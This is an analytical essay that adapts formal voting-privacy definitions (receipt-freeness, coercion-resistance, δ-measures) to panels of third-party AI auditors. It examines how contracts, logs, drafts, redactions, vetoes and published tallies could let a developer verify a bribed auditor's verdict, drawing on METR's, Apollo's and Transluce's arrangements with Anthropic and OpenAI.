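They do consider a corrupt pharmacist, who sees prescriptions and may sell what he knows. Under a stronger property they call independency of receipt-freeness, the company must be unable to tell whether the doctor cheated it, even when the pharmacist reports everything he learns to the company on both sides of the equivalence.

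Dong and colleagues found that the system keeps prescriptions private as long as the company doesn't know the doctors' identities in advance. If the company does know them, it can connect each prescription to a credential and each credential to a doctor. Adding a fresh random number to the credential at every consultation solves this.

Receipt-freeness fails even with fresh credentials. The doctor and the company agree beforehand on the commitment she will use, and she attaches it to the prescription. When the patient goes to the pharmacist, the company sees that commitment alongside the drug it paid her to prescribe and knows she kept the bargain. To stop this, Dong and colleagues had to assume untappable channels, from which outsiders learn nothing, for everything except the identity checks. They admit such channels are difficult to build.

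Untappable channels don't help against a corrupt pharmacist, who receives the prescription as part of his job and can give the company a copy. The doctor has told the company her random numbers, which show that the copy is hers, so her story has to agree with a document she can't change. The company needs evidence from both of them, because the pharmacist's copy doesn't identify the doctor if she keeps her secrets. Dong and colleagues proved that no false story would work when the company has both, and they could not find a reasonable fix.

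Some of these failures reflect a pessimistic reading of the system, since its designers may have intended fresh credentials and private channels. The corrupt pharmacist defeats the system even with those improvements. This case is also the most relevant to auditors, because other people handle their work too.

The same three researchers had first applied receipt-freeness to sealed-bid auctions in *Analysis of a Receipt-Free Auction Protocol in the Applied Pi Calculus* (2011). The briber in an auction wants rivals to bid low so that he can win cheaply. In the longer *Formal Modelling and Analysis of Receipt-Free Auction Protocols in Applied Pi* (2016), they proved that one protocol prevents losing bidders from proving what they bid, and that another does so after a repair. The auctioneer doesn't publish losing bids, so no other bidder has to offset a losing bidder's lie. The definition requires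 only that another bidder offer more than both the true bid and the false one. How much cover a bribed person needs from other participants therefore depends on what the organisers publish, in audits as well as auctions.

### The roles and the new definition

| Election | Prescribing | Audit panel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Voter | Doctor | Auditor |
| Vote | Prescription | Verdict (pass or fail) |
| Coercer or vote-buyer | Drug company | Developer |
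| Tallier | None | Body that combines the verdicts |
| Published tally | Prescriptions that outsiders see | Published certificate |
| Polling booth | Untappable channel | Private channel to the combining body |
| Counterbalancing voter | Second doctor | Second honest auditor |
| Corrupt official | Corrupt pharmacist | Anyone else who handles verdicts |

The developer is a weaker match for its counterparts than the other roles are. A vote-buyer has no official role in the election, and a drug company has none in the consultation, but a developer supplies the model under audit and often provides the computers and pays the fee. In the applied pi calculus, dishonest participants are part of the attacker, so every channel between an auditor and the developer counts as public. Only the auditors' messages to the combining body can be private.

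The definitions that follow are new constructions, and nobody has reviewed them. Let $S$ be a panel's whole procedure, including the combining body, any further auditors and the publication of the certificate, with a gap for two auditors called Ada and Ben. Their processes are $A_1$ and $A_2$, and $v$ is the verdict. The procedure is *verdict-receipt-free* if there is a process $A'$ such that

$$\nu ch.(A' \mid\ !in(ch,x)) \approx A_1\{fail/v\}$$

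$$S[A_1\{pass/v\}^{ch} \mid A_2\{fail/v\}] \approx S[A' \mid A_2\{pass/v\}]$$

These are the voting conditions with a pass as the bought vote and a fail as the honest one. The developer must be unable to distinguish a panel in which Ada passes the model and Ben fails it from one in which they do the opposite. An auditor could then take the developer's money, fail its model and still claim to have passed it as convincingly as if she had.

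The voting definition covers every pair of votes, but this one covers only a developer that pays for a pass. Protection against a competitor that pays for a fail needs the same condition with the verdicts exchanged, and neither version implies the other. Suppose the combining body privately sends a signed acknowledgement to each auditor who fails the model. If the developer pays Ada for a pass, she can still fail the model, keep quiet about the acknowledgement and claim that she passed it. But if a competitor pays her for a fail, the acknowledgement is a receipt that she can use to prove to the competitor that she failed it.

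Coercion-resistance matters more for auditors than for doctors. A drug company can't prescribe for a patient it has never seen, but a developer knows its own model better than any auditor does and could write the entire report. It could also prepare an encrypted verdict and order Ada to submit it. A context $C$ again represents the orders, and the definition considers only contexts whose orders amount to passing the model and giving up her secrets:

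$$S[C[A_1\{?/v\}^{c_1,c_2}] \mid A_2\{fail/v\}] \approx S[A_1\{pass/v\}^{ch} \mid A_2\{fail/v\}]$$

The procedure is *verdict-coercion-resistant* if there is a single process $A'$ such that, for every context of this kind,

$$\nu ch.(C[A'] \mid\ !in(ch,x)) \approx A_1\{fail/v\}$$

$$S[C[A_1\{?/v\}^{c_1,c_2}] \mid A_2\{fail/v\}] \approx S[C[A'] \mid A_2\{pass/v\}]$$

The example of the corrupt pharmacist suggests a third version. Let $S_R$ be the same procedure as $S$, except that another participant, $R$, reports everything he learns to the developer. The panel is verdict-receipt-free *independently of* $R$ if the original definition still holds with $S_R$ in place of $S$. No procedure could satisfy this if $R$ were the combining body, which knows Ada's verdict, or Ben, whose own verdict and the published totals would together reveal hers. But a procedure might satisfy it if $R$ were a clerk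 or a network administrator.

### A toy panel of three

Suppose Ada, Ben and Carla audit the same model. Each sends an encrypted verdict to a tallier, who publishes the number of passes. The tallier is honest, and only he has the decryption key $s$.

In a first version of the protocol, Ada picks a random number $r$, encrypts her verdict as $penc(v,r,pk(s))$, signs the result and posts it on a public board. Ben and Carla do the same. The tallier decrypts the three entries, using the equation

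$$pdec(penc(x,r,pk(s)),s)=x$$

and announces the count. Anyone without $s$ or $r$ learns nothing about Ada's verdict from her entry. But Ada can send $r$ to the developer, which then computes $penc(pass,r,pk(s))$ and compares the result with what she posted. No false number would disguise a fail, so $r$ is a receipt, like the opening key in Fujioka, Okamoto and Ohta's protocol.

In a second version, the tallier adds randomness that Ada doesn't know:

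1. Ada encrypts her verdict as before, but sends the result, $e$, to the tallier over a private channel.
2. The tallier re-encrypts it with his own random number $t$. This gives $e^*=renc(e,t)$, which looks different but contains the same verdict. He posts $e^*$ beside her name.
3. He privately sends her a proof that $e^*$ is a re-encryption of $e$.
4. Once all three auditors have checked their proofs, he decrypts the entries and announces the count.

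Suppose Ada fails the model and 0 stands for a fail. With the prime 23, base 5 and public key 8 from Keeler and Smyth's example, encrypting her verdict with the random number 3 gives (10, 6). The tallier picks $t=4$. He multiplies the first number by $5^4$ and the second by $8^4$, takes remainders modulo 23 and posts (17, 12). Ada would have got the same pair by encrypting a fail with the random number 7, which is 3 + 4, but she knows only the 3. Anyone could try every possibility with numbers this small, so real systems use enormous ones.

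The proof is there because re-encryption would otherwise let the tallier swap Ada's verdict for another, by mistake or on purpose. With it, she has to trust him to keep her secret but not to copy her verdict correctly. An ordinary proof would create a new receipt, since she could show the developer $r$, $e$ and the proof that connects $e$ to the board. The tallier therefore uses a designated-verifier proof, which convinces only the person for whom he makes it. It establishes that *either* $e^*$ is a re-encryption of $e$ *or* the maker of the proof knows Ada's secret key $k$. Ada knows that she didn't make it, so she can conclude that the re-encryption is genuine. The developer can't, because she might have made the proof herself. Two equations express this:

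$$check(dvp(x,renc(x,t),t,pk(k)),\ x,\ renc(x,t),\ pk(k))=ok$$

$$check(dvp(x,y,z,k),\ x,\ y,\ pk(k))=ok$$

The first implies that a proof of a genuine re-encryption passes the check. The second implies that anyone who has $k$ can produce a passing proof for any $x$ and $y$, whether or not $y$ is related to $x$.

Ada can now take the bribe and fail the model. Her process $A'$ sends the tallier $e=penc(fail,r,pk(s))$ and waits for $e^*$ to appear on the board. She then computes a false original, $e'=penc(pass,r,pk(s))$, uses $k$ to forge a proof that $e^*$ is a re-encryption of $e'$, and gives the developer $r$, $k$, $e'$ and the forged proof. The developer confirms that $e'$ contains a pass and that the proof connects it to the entry beside her name, just as it would if she had obeyed. The developer would need $s$ or $t$ to learn what $e^*$ contains, and Ada has neither. It can't detect her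 disobedience from the count either, because Ben's opposite verdict keeps the count the same.

This argument only outlines a proof, and a full proof would have to match the two panels step by step. But the techniques it uses, re-encryption and designated-verifier proofs, are well tested. Lee and others combined them in the voting protocol that Delaune and colleagues showed to be coercion-resistant.

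The second version also defeats a developer that prepares the encrypted pass itself and orders Ada to submit it. She submits her own fail instead and, using only her secret key $k$, forges a proof that connects the developer's message to the board. A more careful developer would generate the key pair itself, have Ada register the public half and withhold $k$ from her. She could then not forge a proof, so the developer could trust any valid one she passed on. The panel would therefore have to make sure that each auditor knows her own secret key, perhaps by having her generate it in front of witnesses.

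The toy protocol fails against a corrupt insider in the same way as the Belgian one. Suppose a clerk can read the messages on the private channel but can't decrypt them. He sends Ada's original message, $e$, to the developer. The developer encrypts a pass with the $r$ that Ada reported, sees that the result doesn't match $e$, and knows that Ada lied.

### What the translation assumes

Some of the assumptions behind the definition and the toy protocol come directly from voting, and others arise only because voters have become auditors:

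- Each auditor can send her verdict over a channel that the developer can't watch. Jonker, Mauw and Pang (2009), in *A Formal Framework for Quantifying Voter-controlled Privacy*, distinguish public channels, anonymous channels that hide only the sender, and untappable channels that hide even the fact that someone sent a message. The toy protocol needs the developer not to see $e$ at all. Another layer of ordinary encryption is no substitute, because Ada could reveal the random number behind that layer too.
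- The developer learns nothing about the verdict from the way an auditor works or writes. Dong and colleagues make a similar exception in their analysis, which doesn't cover a company that recognises a doctor by her prescribing habits.
- An auditor's verdict is an input that could take either value. Jonker and colleagues state the voting counterpart openly: a voter's preferred candidate doesn't depend on the voting system, so the analyst can fix it in advance. If the formal model instead calculated verdicts from test results that Ada and Ben shared, the two would always agree, and the panels in the definition could never occur.
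- At least one other auditor is honest and might plausibly return the opposite verdict.
- The certificate contains only the combined result, without any individual auditor's reasons or signed findings.
- A verdict has only two possible values. Jonker and colleagues argue that evidence can reduce a voter's privacy without destroying it, for example by showing that she did *not* vote for a certain candidate, and that yes-or-no definitions miss this. When the only choices are pass and fail, ruling out one proves the other. With a scale of grades, a developer might pay for partial evidence.
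- The combining body is honest and keeps its decryption key secret.
- Every auditor delivers a verdict. As in voting, the coercion-resistant version leaves out orders to withdraw.
- The developer pays for one auditor's verdict in one audit. It doesn't pay for the panel's result, and neither side expects to do business again.
- The auditor wants to deceive the developer, since the definition guarantees only that a successful lie exists.

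## What a developer can see of an auditor's work

A private channel for the final verdict is of little use to Ada if she has already revealed the verdict. She deals with the developer for weeks before she reaches it, and all those dealings count as public. The upper condition for verdict-receipt-freeness requires a deceptive auditor to behave like an honest one who fails the model, and the lower condition requires her to be indistinguishable from an honest one who passes it. Both can hold only if everything the developer sees an auditor do looks the same whichever verdict she will return.

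This consequence is a new derivation, and it provides a test for each stage of an audit. If what the developer can see depends on the verdict, and Ada can't convincingly fake it, the developer has a receipt. The definition applies whether or not the developer actually looks, just as a polling booth with a large window is a bad booth even if nobody looks in.

METR's work with Anthropic in 2026 is a good test case, because METR describes the terms of each engagement and the terms differ. Nothing suggests that anyone offered or took a bribe.

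### Three engagements on different terms

In September, METR (2026) published *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1*, about how well a new Anthropic model could carry out AI research. In October, METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined part of Anthropic's own account of the dangers its models pose. The November assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research was a much larger job, taking the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff more than eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

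| Engagement | What METR worked from | Anthropic's rights over the text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5.1 summary, 1 September | Ten business days of access to the model, scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and one staff interview | To review and edit it, with METR signing off on the result |
| Misalignment review, 20 October | Anthropic's internal Risk Report | To veto publication and redact any part |
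| Acceleration assessment, 5 November | Extensive internal data and about fifteen staff interviews | To redact non-public information, though METR could disclose that it had |

METR did the September work under an unpaid agreement. The summary appeared in the model's system card, the document a developer publishes about a new model's abilities and risks. In October, Anthropic did not use its veto or its right to redact. Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments but did not change their conclusions. In November, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

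Deep access has not fully replaced the older arrangement. On 9 November, METR (2026) published *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2* on the same unpaid, review-and-edit terms as in September. The summary's observations date from 23 September, before METR had finished the larger assessment.

### Contract, tests and interviews

The contract specifies the auditor, the question, the access and the publication rights. Both sides agree to it before the auditor reaches a verdict, so it can't be a receipt. But it can make a bribe unnecessary if it leaves out the question the developer fears. Honest auditors deal with this by publishing the limits of their work. For instance, in *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5*, METR (2026) explains that it did not aim to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies or to judge the model's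 alignment.

Testing a model shows the developer more of the auditor's work. For the Mythos 5.1 summary, METR used an API, a connection through which outside programs send requests to a model on the developer's servers. The developer can in principle record every prompt and answer. One of METR's tests was a restricted version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a public competition in AI research, and a developer with a full record of the model's attempt could probably work out the score itself.

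METR's confidentiality rules keep a developer's secrets from outsiders and from METR staff who aren't working on the evaluation, but they aren't designed to keep METR's questions from the developer. METR gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and lets only the researchers on that evaluation generate or read its answers.

A record of the tests need not be a receipt for the verdict. If Ada runs a fixed list of tests, the record is the same whether she then passes or fails the model, so she can defy the developer without faking it. But good testers follow up on surprising answers. An auditor who gets an alarming answer and means to report it will want more examples, while one who plans to pass the model in return for a bribe has a reason to stop. Suppose that after such an answer, 80% of auditors who are going to fail the model run extra tests, compared with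 30% of those who are going to pass it. A developer that thought Ada equally likely to obey or defy it, and then saw extra tests, would put the chance that she was obeying at 27%. These figures are invented, but they show how a record can give the developer evidence of the verdict without proving it.

Ada could also stop early and fail the model on the evidence she already has. Strictly speaking, this breaks the upper condition, because she no longer behaves like an ordinary auditor who fails the model. It still meets Küsters and Truderung's definition, which requires only that she reach her goal, because she has delivered a fail without detection. However, stopping early weakens the audit, as would a panel that made every auditor run the same tests regardless of the results. OpenAI's plans for its work with METR, which Mowshowitz quotes, favour better evidence over concealment, since METR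 will set its own priorities and adjust its experiments as it goes along.

If the developer pays Ada *not* to run a certain test, the same record on its servers shows whether she ran it, and she can't delete the entry. To run the test without the developer seeing, she would have to run it elsewhere, which she can't do before release unless she has her own copy of the model.

An auditor who works inside the company may expose her thinking as well as her tests. The company's administrators may be able to read any notes, data analysis and drafts she produces on a company laptop. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic gave METR free tokens for using its models during the November assessment, and that METR used them mostly for data analysis. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project for which its staff will work onsite.

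Notes that record Ada's growing conviction that the model should fail are close to a receipt. She can fake them by writing insincere notes on the laptop and doing her real thinking on paper at home. But she would have to keep the two accounts consistent for weeks, and the false one would have to fit the tests the developer watched her run.

A developer can learn what worries an auditor from the questions she asks in interviews. Those questions are not a receipt of her verdict, since she can pass a model after asking hostile questions or fail it after friendly ones. She can also ask everyone the same questions, so that nobody learns which answer she cares about.

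Publication rules can undo that disguise. Under the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. There may be good reasons for this rule, since employees can be wrong about what their colleagues are doing, but it means that an auditor who wants to use a damaging remark she can't confirm independently has to tell the developer which remark it is. To hide whether her report is favourable, she would have to request attestations she didn't need, for favourable remarks as well as damaging ones.

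### Drafts, redactions and the signed report

A draft containing the verdict can have the same weakness as the photographed ballot. If Ada can show the developer a passing draft and then privately submit a fail, the draft doesn't prove what she submitted. It becomes good evidence when the text the developer reviews has to be the text that counts, because she then can't substitute a different verdict. That was the arrangement for the Mythos 5.1 summary, where METR signed off on the final wording after Anthropic's review.

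A draft is also more useful to a briber than the published report, because it arrives while the verdict can still change. A developer that learns from a draft that it is likely to fail can raise its offer or make a threat. Early sharing is common and has innocent uses, such as catching factual errors. Sato, who works at METR, mentions an interim report that METR shared with OpenAI on 1 August 2025, before publishing its evaluation of GPT-5.

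METR has sometimes let the public see how a text changed. In May 2026, it released two versions of its review of Anthropic's February Risk Report, the original and an update that anticipated Anthropic's revisions, with an appendix on the differences (METR, 2026). Publishing both versions makes it harder for a developer to persuade an auditor without the public noticing, though it hides nothing from the developer.

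A developer learns nothing new from the redaction requests it sends to the auditor, but it has to read the complete report to make them. Redaction therefore hides the evidence from everyone except the developer, who is the main party a secret verdict is supposed to hide it from.

Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, recently ran into this problem when he asked Anthropic for the unredacted November assessment. In a letter of 4 December, White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, declined because the material was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. White accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a copy in confidence by 11 December.

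Some contracts limit how much redaction can mislead readers. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any findings depended heavily on the missing material. OpenAI may not ask Apollo to remove something just because it is unfavourable. These protections do not reduce what the developer sees.

The signed report makes all the earlier clues unnecessary, since Ada can't fake a pass in a document that publicly fails the model.

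### Why reasons give the verdict away

The formal argument that a reasoned report is a receipt needs one equation. Let $report(v,w)$ be a report that supports the verdict $v$ with reasons $w$. Anyone who reads it can tell what it concludes:

$$verdict(report(v,w))=v$$

An ordinary auditor who fails the model signs $report(fail,w)$ and sends it where the developer can read it. Under the upper condition, the deceptive process $A'$ must do the same. The developer applies $verdict$ and gets $fail$, whereas an obedient auditor's report would have given $pass$. The two frames are therefore not statically equivalent, so no $A'$ can satisfy both conditions. This is true even if Ada hands over no secrets, so the procedure also fails the auditing counterpart of vote-privacy.

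Deleting the conclusion would do little to hide it, because readers can infer it from the reasons. METR's May review criticised the small sample and framing of a survey of Anthropic's staff, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. A reader can guess from those findings what METR thought of the evidence.

Deleting the auditor's name would not help much either. Findings describe particular tests, and the developer's servers may show who ran them.

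The toy panel avoids all this because Ada submits only a pass or a fail. She could try to protect a longer report the same way, by sending it privately to the combining body, but a developer with redaction rights must read her reasons before the public does. Her reasons can therefore stay secret from the developer only if no one outside the panel sees them.

If outside auditors gave only verdicts, companies and the public would also lose much of what they want from them. Anthropic says it can't publish all its safety information because some is commercially sensitive or useful to malicious actors. It wants evaluators to see that information and share "evidence and reasoned conclusions" about the risks.

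One objection is that real reports rarely give a simple pass or fail. In May, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Anthropic's models automating research was very low, but judged the evidence in the Risk Report inadequate to establish this. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which came out with the November assessment, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

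If an auditor's findings were mixed, an outsider would find it hard to tell afterwards what a briber had bought. The briber would have less trouble, because they can specify a sentence in advance and check that it appears. Long reviews are often summarized in short sentences for honest reasons. For example, in the system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes METR's findings as consistent with the company's own assessment of how far its models speed up research. A corrupt deal could require the auditor to use wording that would support a sentence like that.

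### When editing amounts to voting

Delaune, Kremer and Ryan remark that coercion-resistance cannot hold if the coercer can vote in the voter's place. A developer that could decide an auditor's published verdict would be in the same position. An unrestricted right to edit would give it that power, since it could change "fails" to "passes" and publish the result under the auditor's name. No protocol could then help the auditor, because she would no longer control her own verdict.

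The September terms did not go that far, because METR had to sign off on the final text. An auditor with that right still controls her vote because she can refuse to sign, but she can't refuse without the developer noticing. If the developer proposes exact wording and waits for her signature, she can't seem to obey while sending a verdict of her own.

A veto, which Anthropic held in October, lets a developer suppress a fail but not create a pass, so it resembles forced abstention in voting. If the auditor is honest, every review the developer allows out is honest too, and the harm comes from the reviews it suppresses.

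That harm can be large if a developer commissions several reviews. Suppose that honest auditors mistakenly pass a certain dangerous model 10% of the time, and that their mistakes are independent. The developer orders five reviews and vetoes every fail. The chance that it gets at least one pass to publish is

$$1-0.9^5\approx 0.41$$

By vetoing reviews, the developer has raised the chance of a false certificate from 10% to 41% without bribing anyone. This works only if the public doesn't know about the vetoed reviews. An auditor who could announce each review when it starts, and report any later veto, would remove most of the advantage.

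When Anthropic used its right to redact in November, it removed evidence but left the verdict in place, and METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions. Redaction would be closer to the voting case if a developer could delete the one alarming finding from a list of reassuring ones and the auditor could not mention the deletion. The right to discuss redactions therefore protects the auditor's vote as well as her readers. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain publicly the conditions and limitations of its work at OpenAI as an essential part of the agreement. Apollo calls this broader right "meta-transparency".

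### What the report cannot prove

Although a signed report proves which verdict the auditor gave, it is much weaker evidence of the effort behind it. Ada can sell a pass without writing a false sentence. Suppose that a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 5% of attempts. If she lets it try once, it will probably fail. If she lets it try fifty times, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is

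$$1-0.95^{50}\approx 0.92$$

An auditor who wanted to pass the model could make one attempt, report accurately that it failed, and supply a false certificate. She could also choose tests that are too easy to reveal anything, or leave an awkward transcript out of the report.

Publishing the methods makes this harder. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that evaluators should share as much of their evidence as they can, so that readers can tell which evaluators are competent and tough, and companies find it harder to get away with using overly friendly ones. A reader who learned that Ada had made only one attempt would discount her pass. But Cotra, who works at METR, concedes that outsiders generally still have to trust that evaluators are not lying outright. Even METR published only an appendix on its methods, without the prompts or the code, for its investigation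 of a security incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Redactions mean that readers must take more on trust. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), Mowshowitz (2026) reads METR as implying that it had a stronger case than it could publish. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. An auditor has to use judgement to interpret such evidence, so a corrupt auditor could favour the client without contradicting any fact in the file.

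The developer can check more of this than the public can. If Ada promised to make only one attempt, the developer can use its servers to confirm that she made only one. The servers can't record what she does on her own computer with data she has already collected, or the tests she runs on a copy of the model elsewhere. The developer could check less if auditors used sealed hardware and attested evaluations, which let them run tests that it can't read.

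The developer also can't tell whether its money made any difference. If the evidence is ambiguous, Ada might have passed the model anyway, and a pass she sold looks the same as one she would have given without a bribe. An auditor who is already leaning towards a pass has good reason to hide this while she negotiates.

The auditor's report also doesn't prove that she will stay silent, and no receipt could. She may have kept notes or may remember the result she left out, and she could take it to a regulator years later. The developer can encourage her to keep quiet by offering her future access to its models.

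## What the published result reveals when auditors are few

Suppose the panel keeps Ada's reasons confidential, and she and the other auditors submit only a pass or a fail. The panel still has to publish a result, and with only a few auditors, the developer can learn a great deal from it.

### A single auditor

Verdict-receipt-freeness compares two panels in which Ada and Ben exchange verdicts. A developer that hires only Ada has no Ben, and without him the lower condition becomes

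$$S[A_1\{pass/v\}^{ch}] \approx S[A']$$

The upper condition still requires $A'$ to deliver a fail, so the left side publishes a pass and the right side publishes a fail. The developer can tell them apart by reading the certificate. No procedure can meet both conditions, however good its private channels are. This applies to any organisation that signs its own report, as METR does.

The definition by Dreier, Lafourcade and Lakhnech in *Defining Privacy for Weighted Votes, Single and Multi-Voter Coercion* gives the opposite answer but no more protection. They accept that a result always leaks some information and require only that nothing else does. If two elections publish the same result, the attacker must be unable to tell them apart. With one auditor, a pass and a fail never produce the same published result, so the arrangement satisfies the definition trivially. Dreier and colleagues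 acknowledge that their definition can hold even when the result leaks too much.

### Unanimous panels

The toy panel of Ada, Ben and Carla publishes the number of passes. Suppose the developer pays Ada for a pass, she fails the model anyway, and Ben and Carla fail it too. The count is zero, so the developer knows that she cheated. This can happen even if the panel is verdict-receipt-free, because the definition compares only panels in which one of Ada and Ben passes the model and the other fails it, and in those the count is never zero.

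Delaune, Kremer and Ryan accept the same limit for elections, where a unanimous result reveals every vote. This is harmless in a large election because unanimity almost never happens. If each of 500 honest voters has a 35% chance of choosing the coercer's candidate, the chance that none of them does is $0.65^{500}$, or less than $10^{-93}$. Suppose instead that each honest auditor has a 20% chance of wrongly passing a model that should fail. Ben and Carla both fail it with probability $0.8^2=0.64$, so if Ada defies the coercer by failing it too, the count exposes her nearly two times in three.

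A larger panel would help, but Ada would still depend on other people's mistakes. Auditors are supposed to report a fact about the model, so an honest colleague can cancel out her fail only by wrongly passing the model.

Better auditors make fewer such mistakes. If the error rate falls from 20% to 5%, the chance that the count exposes Ada rises from 64% to 90%. Ada is harder to expose when the model is borderline, but a false certificate is most dangerous when the model clearly fails.

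### Measuring what the coercer learns

Under the swap definition, Ada is safe as long as Ben *could* have passed the model, however unlikely that was. Küsters, Truderung and Vogt (2012) replaced this yes-or-no test with a number, δ, in a definition that first appeared in 2010. Their coercer observes the election, exchanges messages with the voter and finally outputs 1 if he thinks she obeyed. A voting system is δ-coercion-resistant if she has a counter-strategy that meets two conditions:

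- it achieves her goal, such as a vote for her own candidate, with a probability of practically 1;
- for every coercer,

$$\Pr[\text{outputs }1\mid\text{she obeys}]-\Pr[\text{outputs }1\mid\text{she uses the counter-strategy}]\le\delta$$

apart from a negligible allowance for someone breaking the cryptography.

The definition is still in use. Qiao, Arapinis and Zacharias (2026), in *On the Necessity of Pre-agreed Secrets for Thwarting Last-minute Coercion*, explain the second condition to mean that the coercer gains no more advantage than he would from seeing the tally alone.

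*Verifiability, Privacy, and Coercion-Resistance* illustrates the definition with a bribe. The coercer pays the voter $100 if he outputs 1 and may harm her if he outputs 0. If δ is 0.8, obeying him can raise her chance of getting the money by up to 80 percentage points, which is a strong reason to obey. If δ is 0, obeying does not change her chance of being paid.

They also calculate the lowest δ that any protocol can achieve, by imagining an ideal one in which a trusted authority collects the votes and publishes only the totals. Let $A^i_r$ be the probability of the result $r$ if the coerced voter votes for $i$, her own choice, and $A^j_r$ its probability if she votes for $j$, as the coercer ordered. His best strategy is to believe her whenever the result is at least as likely under $j$ as under $i$. Call the set of those results $M_{i,j}$. Then

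$$\delta_{min}=\max_j\sum_{r\in M_{i,j}}(A^j_r-A^i_r)$$

where the maximum covers all the orders he might give.

Küsters and colleagues plot this minimum for an election in which 30% of honest voters abstain and the rest split equally between two candidates. With one other honest voter, the formula gives 0.65. The coercer learns nothing if each candidate gets one vote, which has a probability of 0.35 whether or not the coerced voter obeys, but any other result gives her away. With more honest voters the minimum falls:

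| Other honest voters | Lowest possible δ |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 0.09 |
| 500 | 0.04 |

The minimum is still above zero with 500 voters. Real systems can do worse than this minimum, but not better. Küsters and colleagues found that Bingo Voting, which uses a trusted random number generator in the polling booth, achieves the minimum. ThreeBallot, a paper system in which each voter fills in three ballots and keeps a copy of one, does not, and a version of it gives almost no protection when there are ten candidates.

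### The calculation for auditors

To apply this formula to a panel, suppose again that the model should fail and that each of Ada's colleagues independently has a 0.2 chance (an invented figure) of wrongly passing it. The developer wants Ada to pass it, and everything works perfectly except that the panel has to publish its result.

Take first a panel that publishes only the majority verdict. It has $2m+1$ members, so Ada has $2m$ colleagues. Let $X$ be the number of them who pass the model. If Ada passes it too, the panel passes it when $X\ge m$. If she fails it, the panel passes it only when $X\ge m+1$. The developer sees one of two results, and its best strategy is to believe her if the panel passes the model. Its advantage is

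$$\delta=\Pr[X\ge m]-\Pr[X\ge m+1]=\Pr[X=m]=\binom{2m}{m}\,0.2^m\,0.8^m$$

δ is the probability that Ada is pivotal, meaning that her colleagues split evenly and her verdict decides the result.

If the panel publishes the number of passes, the count is $X+1$ when Ada obeys and $X$ when she defies the developer. A count of $k$ therefore has probability $\Pr[X=k-1]$ in one case and $\Pr[X=k]$ in the other. Binomial probabilities rise to a peak and then fall, so the developer should believe her when the count is above the peak. Adding up the differences from there gives

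$$(\Pr[X=k^*]-\Pr[X=k^*+1])+(\Pr[X=k^*+1]-\Pr[X=k^*+2])+\dots$$

where $k^*$ is the peak. Everything cancels except the first term, so δ is the largest single binomial probability.

| Auditors | δ if only the majority is public | δ if the count is public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.154 | 0.41 |
| 7 | 0.082 | 0.39 |
| 9 | 0.046 | 0.34 |

For three auditors, $X$ is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 0.64, 0.32 and 0.04. The value of δ is 0.32 for a majority result and 0.64 for a count.

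Publishing only the majority verdict protects Ada more than adding auditors does. A panel of three that hides its count protects her slightly better than a panel of nine that reveals it. The smaller panel also never lets the developer be certain what she did. Suppose the developer initially thought Ada equally likely to obey or defy it. It should put the chance that she obeyed at 90% if a majority of the three pass the model, and at 40% if a majority fail it. If the panel of three published its count, zero passes would prove that she defied the developer, and three would prove that she obeyed.

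### When honest auditors agree

More accurate auditors raise δ if the count is published, but lower it if only the majority is published. For a panel of three, reducing the error rate from 20% to 5% raises δ from 0.64 to 0.90 under the first rule and lowers it from 0.32 to 0.095 under the second. If an auditor's colleagues made no errors, δ would be 1 under the first rule and 0 under the second.

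So a majority result removes the need for an honest colleague who makes a mistake. If Ben and Carla both fail the model, the panel fails it whatever Ada does, and the result reveals nothing about her. The swap definition can't express this, because it always has Ben change his verdict to balance hers. The result-based definition of Dreier and colleagues can. For a panel of three, it includes the condition

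$$S[A_1\{pass/v\}^{ch}\mid A_2\{fail/v\}\mid A_3\{fail/v\}]\approx S[A'\mid A_2\{fail/v\}\mid A_3\{fail/v\}]$$

in which nobody but Ada changes anything. The second version of the toy panel should meet this condition if the tallier announces only the majority and keeps the count to himself.

Dreier and colleagues prove that the result-based and swap definitions of vote-privacy, receipt-freeness and coercion-resistance are equivalent under a property they call Equality of Votes, which holds when two elections have the same result exactly when one set of votes is a rearrangement of the other. A published count of passes has this property, but a majority doesn't, since two fails and three fails give the same result. If a panel promises to publish only its majority and then leaks the count, perhaps through a log file, the panel could still satisfy the swap definition but would fail the result-based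 one.

The definition was devised for shareholders, whose votes carry different weights. It would also suit a panel whose lead auditor has two votes, where swapping her verdict with a junior colleague's could change the total even if everyone behaved honestly.

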